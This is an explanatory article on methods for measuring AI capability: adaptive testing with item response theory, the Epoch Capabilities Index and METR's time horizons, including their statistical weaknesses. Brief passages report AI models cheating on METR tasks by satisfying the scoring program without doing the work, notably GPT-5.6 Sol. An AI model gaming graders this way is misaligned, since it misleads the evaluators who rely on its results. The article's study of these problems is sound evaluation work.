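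3. Recalculate the standard error. Stop if it is below a chosen threshold and the model has answered at least 30 items, or if the model has answered 500.
4. Otherwise, work out how much information each unused item would provide at the new estimate, give the model one of the best five at random, and return to step 2. The random choice keeps the test from relying on one type of question.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop, but always chooses the single most informative item and normally stops after a fixed number of items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same procedure for safety tests.

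Hofmann and colleagues tested their method on snapshots taken during the training of six models. They estimated the items' parameters from 102 other models, then checked how well a snapshot's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that measures the same ability. With ten randomly chosen items and ordinary accuracy, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random items by ability instead of accuracy reduced the error to 14.1 places, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items the three errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so adaptive selection hardly improved the predictions, but it still more than halved the random movement in scores from one snapshot to the next. On MMLU, the adaptive test predicted rank better than random selection and had less random movement in its scores, with a fiftieth of the items.

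The adaptive test also avoided faulty questions without anyone having to find them first. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. Mislabelled questions usually have low discrimination, meaning they separate strong models from weak ones poorly. The formula used to select questions squares the discrimination, so these questions are rarely chosen.

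A short test can also be the same for every model. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) used results from more than 5,000 models to pick the most informative of 28,632 items in six benchmarks, keeping less than 3% of them. This subset was enough to reconstruct a model's score on each full benchmark with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points, and its overall score with an error of 0.58 points.

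Li and colleagues report the shortest tests. On HellaSwag, they used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items, and their ability estimates differed from the full-benchmark estimates by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. On WinoGrande, they needed 70 items to come about as close as metabench did with 133. When the ability estimates are converted back into accuracy, the errors average 2.0 points on HellaSwag and 4.8 on WinoGrande, where 100 random items did almost as well, at 4.9. An error of nearly 5 points is small enough to tell a strong model from a weak one but too large to choose between two models with similar accuracy.

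The standard errors of these tests also seem too small. Li and colleagues set the standard error threshold at 0.1 for the HellaSwag result, which should mean a typical error of about 0.08, half of what they observed. Differences between the two ways of estimating ability may explain part of the gap. Another likely cause is the choice of items. To reach a standard error of 0.1 with 41 items, the items must provide an average information of 2.4 each, which requires a discrimination above 3 even if every item is perfectly matched to the model's ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that very high estimates of discrimination are often partly luck, and an adaptive test selects for items with such estimates.

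Adaptive tests can also be less accurate for new models. When Li and colleagues estimated the parameters of the science benchmark ARC from models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all the items no earlier model has solved get the same maximum difficulty. A model better than all its predecessors will reach those items quickly, and the test then can't rank them by difficulty. They recommend re-estimating the parameters regularly, which means running new models on the full benchmark. Adaptive testing therefore saves the most work for developers who test many similar models, such as successive snapshots of one model, and the least for those who want to measure a model that outperforms all earlier ones.

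### Eleven benchmarks under the same formula

Researchers can also use the information formula to judge a whole benchmark. *Lost in Benchmarks?* fits the four-parameter model, which has both a floor and a ceiling, to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. The study tested 12 models, eight of them strong for their time and four deliberately weak.

The researchers mainly found that the benchmarks were too easy for the best models. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. The researchers also calculated each item's headroom, which is how steeply its curve still rises at the best model's ability. Headroom was low on most benchmarks, and lowest on GSM8K and the ARC science questions. No benchmark did well on every measure, and even Chinese SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that ranked best overall, came ninth of 11 on the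 ceiling measure.

Many items had unusually high floors, which the researchers read as a sign that models had seen the answers in training. Items in TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, two sets of science questions, often had low ceilings, which the researchers attributed to vague or badly designed questions.

These diagnoses of individual items are uncertain because the researchers estimated four parameters per item from only 12 right-or-wrong answers. If all 12 models fail an item, it may be very hard (high b) or impossible to answer (low d), and the data can't show which. TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond had the lowest ceilings and were also among the three hardest benchmarks, so some of their supposedly flawed items were probably just hard. By the summer of 2026, the best models scored about 95% on GPQA Diamond, so most of its questions were answerable. Attributing failures on hard items to a low ceiling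 would also make the benchmarks look easier than they were.

The study gives better evidence for choosing items by information. The researchers ranked the strong models on 1,000 items selected this way and compared the result with rankings by human preference. The agreement they report corresponds to 20 of 21 pairs of models in the same order, compared with 13 when they used all 41,871 items. Items chosen for high discrimination alone did much worse. They separated weak models from strong ones sharply, but at a difficulty that every strong model had passed, so all the strong models got practically the same score. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, though, and the researchers had used the same models to estimate the item parameters.

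### Where difficulty values come from

All of these methods infer difficulty from which models fail each question, so they need no theory of what makes a question hard and work for any benchmark with enough results. They assume that the same things will be hard for the next model as for previous ones. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions from the answers of 35 models, and they stress that the result describes how hard a question is for models, not for people.

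Explaining a model's failure by this kind of difficulty is circular, because calling an item hard means only that other models failed it too. A question with a wrong answer key looks hard, and so does one that every model misreads in the same way. Predicting results for other models or other questions can avoid this circularity. When Li and colleagues left 321 models of one family, Mixtral, out of their item estimates for ARC, their adaptive test measured those models with an average error of 0.091, against 0.084 for a random selection of models. *RIDE* trained a program to rewrite competition problems so that they would rank as harder, and the rewritten problems lowered the scores of 26 models by an average of about 22%. Difficulty estimated from models therefore carries over to other models and questions. But today's language models learn from similar data, and a system built differently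 might fail on different questions.

Human working time is an independent measure of difficulty, in units anyone can understand. METR uses it for its time horizon. Using it this way means assuming that what takes people longer is also harder for models. That assumption fails for long but simple work, such as copying a thousand addresses, and for short puzzles that require an unusual idea. The time also depends on who does the work. Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code.

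Expert ratings record what an item demands before any model has tried it. The *ADELE technical blog* describes how the ADeLe project rates items on 18 dimensions and uses the ratings to check whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. Unlike a difficulty score inferred from failures, a rating can show why an item is hard. This depends on the raters knowing which demands matter and on the model solving the item in the way they imagine. A model that has memorised the answer faces none of the rated demands. Experts also judge difficulty by how hard an item is for people, which may explain why NIST found only a weak link between the writers' difficulty labels and models' failures on GPQA-Diamond.

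A designer can also build difficulty into the questions, for example by increasing the number of digits in a multiplication or the number of steps in a puzzle. The designer can then generate any number of new items at a known level, including levels no model has reached. This approach assumes that the chosen parameter controls what makes the task hard and that nothing else changes with it. Multiplying 4,000 by 2,000 is easier than multiplying 487 by 629, although the numbers are longer. *RIDE* makes the same objection to counting reasoning steps, since a model may find a shortcut, and the count ignores how hard each calculation is. Equal increases in the parameter also don't produce equal increases in difficulty. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from errors, it completes about 90% of ten-step puzzles and 37% of hundred-step ones, and adding ten steps lowers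 its completion rate by less the longer the puzzle already is.

Because these measures go wrong for different reasons, a tester can check one against another. If models consistently fail questions that experts rate as easy, the answer key may be wrong, or the models may lack a skill the experts took for granted.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory can treat a whole benchmark as if it were one item. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which places many models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

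expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α, which Epoch calls the benchmark's slope, corresponds to an item's discrimination. The only difference from the two-parameter model is that the outcome is a score between 0 and 100% instead of a single right or wrong answer.

Two benchmarks can have the same difficulty and still behave very differently. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their values of α are 0.08 and 0.21:

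| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models of similar capability better, but it stops being useful sooner.

Models can be compared even if they took different tests. If one model scores 39% on WeirdML and another scores 72% on ARC-AGI, the formula puts them at about 140 and 150. This works because other models have taken both benchmarks, and their results show how difficult the two are relative to each other. In practice, Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are informative about capability.

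Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and values of α together, which also gives a range of plausible values for each. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's margin applies to its position relative to them.

The index has grown quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives index values for 264 models. In the original data, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the formula describes the scores used to fit it, which is easier than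 predicting new ones. Ho and colleagues also suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Nearly every model scored close to zero on those, and such scores give little information about how far a benchmark's difficulty exceeds a model's ability.

### More than one kind of ability

The index is based on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues concede that this is false but defend it as the simplest thing to try. Their data include benchmarks where it fails. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

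Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns systematically. It finds one large component that all the benchmarks share and a much smaller second one of borderline statistical significance. Models that rank high on the second component are good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and mathematics.

That is weak evidence against a single scale when the only test-takers are language models. Epoch AI also found that the median correlation between benchmarks was 0.68 within a category and 0.79 across categories. If abilities such as coding and mathematics were largely separate, benchmarks in the same category should have correlated more strongly. The correlations are partly a product of the sample, though. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so any two benchmarks that cover several years of models will correlate well. Among models released in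 the same month, specialisation would matter more.

The assumption that questions have a single order of difficulty fails when people and models are placed on the same scale. Most people do well on ARC-AGI's puzzles, on which models long did poorly, but score hardly better than chance on GPQA's science questions, which the best models now mostly answer correctly.

A September 2026 extension of the index deals with this by estimating four separate abilities for each test-taker, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. The test-takers include nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The extension predicts held-out scores much better than a single ability does, and it places the best models above every human group in scientific knowledge but below the experts on abstract puzzles.

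A profile of four abilities is more realistic than a single number, but much of its detail depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the scores. Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and without added assumptions, repeated runs of the estimation produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed on the four abilities only after the analysts required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and assumed that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and some forecasts of when models would overtake those groups shifted by years as a result.

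### Order without distance

Lewis argues that even if one ability were enough for the index to rank models correctly, a ten-point gain would not always be the same amount of progress. On a thermometer, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Lewis thinks that no measure of AI capability has this property, and that we need it to say whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

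The distances in the index come from the logistic curve. Before scaling for α, a model that scores 27% is one unit below a benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, so the second gap is twice the first. With a straight line instead of the curve, the gaps would be 23 and 38 points, and the second would be only 1.65 times the first. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with a floor and a ceiling, and it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, so the data hardly help to choose between the two.

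Lewis considers this a minor problem, because reasonable curves give similar overall trends. The larger problem is the assumption that all benchmarks follow a curve of the same shape, which can be shifted or stretched but not bent. For example, the index could be redefined so that every point above 140 counts as two. If each benchmark's curve were bent to match, the predicted scores and rankings would stay the same, but progress above 140 would look twice as fast. Only the assumption of a common shape rules this out, and without it the data determine only the order of the models. Lewis points out that real benchmarks fit this assumption only approximately.

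The choice of benchmarks matters too, because designers build tests that separate the models of their day. Progress on the index accelerated in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time, concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since then discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so some of the acceleration may come from a change in the tests. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since the newer benchmarks may simply be better at separating models, which the formula would handle correctly.

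Early results from the index show how hard its distances are to check. Ho and colleagues found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although it impressed many people less. They suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that the estimates for the oldest models were unreliable. Lewis replies that the step sizes follow from the modelling assumptions, so there is no reason to expect them to match anyone's impressions.

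A Rasch model would answer part of the objection, because an extra unit would then have the same effect on an AI model's odds of success on every benchmark. But the units would still measure success on benchmark questions, and doubling the odds of a right answer on a mathematics test doesn't mean a model is twice as good at mathematics. Lewis doesn't rule out a better scale in the future, since early thermometers with different liquids also disagreed until physicists had a theory of temperature.

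The objection is convincing against claims about the speed of progress, such as the claim that it doubled in a certain year. It is much weaker against rankings, and Lewis accepts that models which do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others. It also doesn't affect the index's predictions of benchmark scores, because they don't depend on what a unit of capability means. Epoch AI publishes a chart that converts index values into expected scores. Going from 140 to 150 should add about 20 points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, which anyone can check by running the tests.

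## The breakdown point and the time horizon

Testers can describe a model by its breakdown point, the level of difficulty or stress at which its success rate falls to a stated value, often 50%. METR's time horizon is a breakdown point measured in hours of skilled human work. An ability score of 150 on Epoch AI's index, by contrast, means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale.

Let p(x) be a model's success rate on tasks of difficulty x. The model's breakdown point for a success rate q is the value of x at which p(x) = q. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines METR's measure this way, assuming that success always falls as difficulty rises, so the curve crosses q only once. In the earlier example, Model A's 50% breakdown point lies between levels three and four, and Models B and C have none.

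### Lucky successes, average scores and running time

The hardest item a model has solved is a poor guide to its breakdown point, because solving it depends partly on luck and the number of attempts. A model with a 5% chance on each of 20 very hard tasks has a 64% chance of solving at least one. With six runs of each task, all independent, that chance rises to 99.8%. The model's success rate on those tasks is still 5%, and its breakdown point hasn't changed.

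Average accuracy depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. If the tester drops the two easiest levels from the example, A's score falls from 60% to 33%, but A still breaks down between levels three and four. The estimated breakdown point still depends on which tasks the tester uses at each level, since other tasks at the same level might give a different success rate.

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, though many readers mistake it for how long an agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide up the problems. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex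 system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

### How METR measures a time horizon

For most of 2026, METR used a suite called Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result as a pass or a fail.

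METR starts by timing people. It hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A typical task gets about four attempts. METR leaves out the failed ones and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid set of human times, so it used an expert's estimate.

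METR then chooses a scaffold for the model, adjusts the scaffold on a small, separate set of tasks, and runs the model on the full suite, typically six to eight times per task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as satisfying the scoring program without doing the work.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve to the passes and fails:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 would succeed on about 70% of three-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Each doubling of task length divides this model's odds of success by about 1.5.

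METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's results most probable. It weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times.

METR estimates the margin of error by bootstrapping, which means refitting the curve to many random resamples of the results. Each resample draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, and can draw the same family, task or run more than once. METR reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. A wide range means the horizon depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

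### Human time instead of estimated difficulty

METR's formula is the logistic curve of item response theory, with ln h as the model's ability and ln t as the item's difficulty. METR measures difficulty by how long people take on the task instead of inferring it from many models' failures. METR also fits a slope for each AI model, whereas the two-parameter version of item response theory fits a slope, called discrimination, for each item.

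METR can therefore fit each model without using other models' results, but the horizon will be wrong wherever human time is a poor measure of how difficult tasks are for models.

Nguyen and Fithian checked for such errors. They used the runs of 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI, and compared this difficulty with how long the task takes people. The two agreed well over the whole suite, but difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Accounting for this flat stretch improved predictions on unseen task families, mostly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

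They also found that, on a common scale, METR's published horizons match their own estimates of the models' abilities almost perfectly, and more closely than their corrected horizons do. METR's chart may thus be a better record of ability, in the sense of item response theory, than of how long a task each model can do. The finding also means that using a familiar unit doesn't fully answer Lewis's objection to Epoch's index, because equal steps in the logarithm of human time aren't always equal steps in difficulty.

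Near their breakdown points, real models resemble B more than C. They tend to succeed every time or fail every time on a given task, so a 50% success rate does not mean that each result is like a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across all 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs on one task, either every run succeeded or every run failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

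### From two seconds to a working week

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. The blog post *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. In December 2025 METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, wrote for METR that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

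METR (2026) switched to the larger suite in January. The change lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%. Most of the new values fell within the old intervals, so those intervals were about the right width. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the curve past all the data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated after a month of use. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

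After that, METR often couldn't give a time horizon. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. The tasks were too few and too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, because locating a breakdown point requires enough tasks that are too hard for the model.

Cheating caused a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later that month. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. In its November summary, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this judgment mainly on a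 single research task and information from Anthropic.

The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November brought horizons back into measurable range. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had given only a 20% chance that the best horizon would pass about 40 hours by the end of the year.

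### Few long tasks

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more, so a few results can greatly change a strong model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) made this objection to the original suite, which had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the best models at the time. Most of those 14 were cybersecurity or machine learning problems, which AI developers train their models to solve. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, without making the model better at other long tasks.

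A few tasks can change a model's estimated horizon substantially. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, with solutions, and asked developers not to train on them. In a METR research note from March 2026, Alexander Barry refitted the curves without those tasks. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 10%, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning research. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of these tasks, and from 25–50% to 86–100% on three others.

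Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry thinks the successes are genuine, since Opus 4.6 is also strong on other tasks that involve optimising a program. Even so, about five hours of the model's time horizon come from its strength in one kind of work.

Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. The choice of curve matters less, though reasonable alternatives lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Adding longer tasks raises the ceiling, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising with human time at the same rate beyond 30 hours. There could be another flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes.

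### Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats each task's human time as exact. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Averaging four successful attempts would reduce the factor of three to about 1.65. Most of the longest tasks have only an expert estimate, so the human times are least reliable at the task lengths where the best models break down.

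Random errors of this kind tend to inflate the highest horizons. The tasks with the longest recorded times are partly those whose times happen to be too long, so a model that solves them gets credit for more hours than it should. To judge the size of the effect, Barry added extra noise to the human times, watched how the horizons changed, and projected the trend back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by about a third:

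| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard analysis | 11 h 59 min |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The last value is almost exactly the lower end of METR's interval. The correction is very uncertain, and Barry can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A simpler check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

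Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish, but the average includes only people who finished. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28–47%. Kwa defends the omission by arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, and also notes that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would add about 25% to the human times.

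The time horizon also depends on the people METR hires. A top engineer at an AI company, or anyone already familiar with the project, would be faster. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. Measured against an experienced member of the team, the same model would have a shorter horizon.

These errors matter much less for the trend than for any single model's horizon. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Kwa defends the long-run trend more firmly than the value for any one model, because the tasks differ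 in length by a factor of about 10,000, which makes an error by a factor of two or three comparatively small.

An error that grows with task length would change the shape of the trend, though. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks relative to easy ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR. Kwa mentions a similar worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that a consistent error in the expert estimates for long tasks could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

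### Tidy tasks and other kinds of work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score nearly all of the results in the 2026 suite. Real work often involves other people, unclear goals and irreversible mistakes. METR accepts this objection and found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Their success also dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Kwa adds that developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, so it's hard to build an automatically scored test that doesn't overstate how well models do elsewhere.

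Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the open-ended tasks that METR added in November. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those from the companies' data. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR hadn't measured those horizons directly.

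Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR found that they were fairly similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where an agent has to read and operate a screen. Poor perception was one reason. A model with a four-hour horizon in software might therefore have a horizon of two to six minutes in visual computer use. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, and says its headline figures describe only the kinds of task in its suite.

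In some kinds of work, longer tasks may not be harder for models. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test consists of freelance software jobs with real prices. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. Kwa doesn't know why. Price may be a bad measure of working time, or working time may be a bad measure of difficulty for these jobs. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that used actual human times and still found only a weak link with success. One was METR's own study of video understanding, and the other covered a broad range of labour-market tasks.

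A tester can still fit a logistic curve to such data and read off a horizon, but the result will be very unstable. Raising a model's success rate from 50% to 55% on tasks at its horizon makes the horizon 1.4 times as long if the slope is 0.6, but more than seven times as long if the slope is 0.1.

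## How steeply success falls, and what follows for high reliability

A 50% time horizon is one point on a model's success curve. Few people would give work to a model that fails half the time, so they also need to know how long a task it can complete 80% or 99% of the time. That depends on the curve's slope, which is how fast success falls as tasks get harder. The slope is much more difficult to measure than the 50% horizon, and small errors in it cause large errors in the estimated time horizons at high success rates.

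### Two models that change places

METR's logistic curve can be turned round to give the task length t at which a model succeeds with any probability p. METR writes it as

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. At 50% the bracket equals 1, so t is simply h. At 80% the bracket is 1/4 and at 99% it is 1/99. The exponent makes these fractions smaller still when the slope is below 1, and larger when it is above 1.

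Suppose Model X has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.7, while Model Y has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 1.5:

| Success rate | Longest task for X | Longest task for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20 seconds | 5.6 minutes |
| 90% | 10 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 80% | 33 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 92 hours | 8.7 hours |

X looks twice as capable as Y on a chart of 50% horizons, but Y can do longer tasks than X at an 80% success rate, and tasks 17 times as long at 99%. The two curves cross at tasks of about 65 minutes, where both models succeed 71% of the time. Y succeeds more often on shorter tasks, and X on longer ones.

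The better model therefore depends on how much a failure matters. Y suits short work that no one checks. X may suit someone who can easily test each attempt, because a 10% chance of solving a two-week problem is worth having if the attempts are independent.

### A constant chance of failing

The logistic curve describes how success falls but doesn't explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple explanation based on the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a half-life of four hours succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour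 tasks.

This would happen if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them ruined the whole. It would also explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by repeating the process. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

A constant hazard rate fixes the ratios between horizons. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. Ord found that the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's original data about as well as the logistic one, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. METR's early estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, whereas a constant hazard rate predicts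 about a third.

The theory also gives the delay between one model succeeding at a task half the time and a later model succeeding 99% of the time. The factor of 70 between the 50% and 99% horizons is about six doublings. With horizons doubling every seven months, as they were when Ord wrote, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in late 2026, the delay would be a little under two years.

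METR's human test-takers did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the predicted success rate at 12 hours is about 6%, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also warned that the curve combines results from people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard rate, the weaker ones would fail early, and the successes on long tasks would come mostly from the stronger ones.

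### A falling chance of failing

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how parts wear out:

P(success) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s stretches the whole curve, and the shape k sets how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's model. When k is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for an ageing machine. When k is below 1, the rate falls, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models.

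The result changed Ord's mind, according to *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. k had also changed little as models improved. Nearly all the progress had come from increases in the scale, which lengthen the horizons at every success rate by the same factor.

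For a fixed 50% horizon, a lower k is better on long tasks and worse on short ones. With a horizon of four hours, the three shapes give:

| Shape | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | 10% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (constant hazard) | 3.5 minutes | 77 minutes | 13 hours |
| k = 0.6 (typical model) | 12 seconds | 36 minutes | 30 hours |
| k = 0.37 (people) | 0.15 seconds | 11 minutes | 103 hours |

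METR's shortest tasks take about a second, so the 0.15-second figure comes entirely from extending the curve beyond the data and shouldn't be taken as a fact about people.

### Errors per step

Another way to think about long tasks is to count steps instead of minutes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from an agent that gets each step right with probability q and never recovers from an error. Its chance of completing n steps is qⁿ, so the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of p is

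n = ln(p) / ln(q)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has even odds of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has even odds of completing 693 steps. This gain of less than one percentage point would look like levelling off on a single-step benchmark, but it makes the tasks the agent can complete at even odds ten times as long. This is Ord's constant hazard rate measured per step, and requiring high reliability shortens the tasks just as sharply. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the agent can complete only about 10 steps with a 99% success rate.

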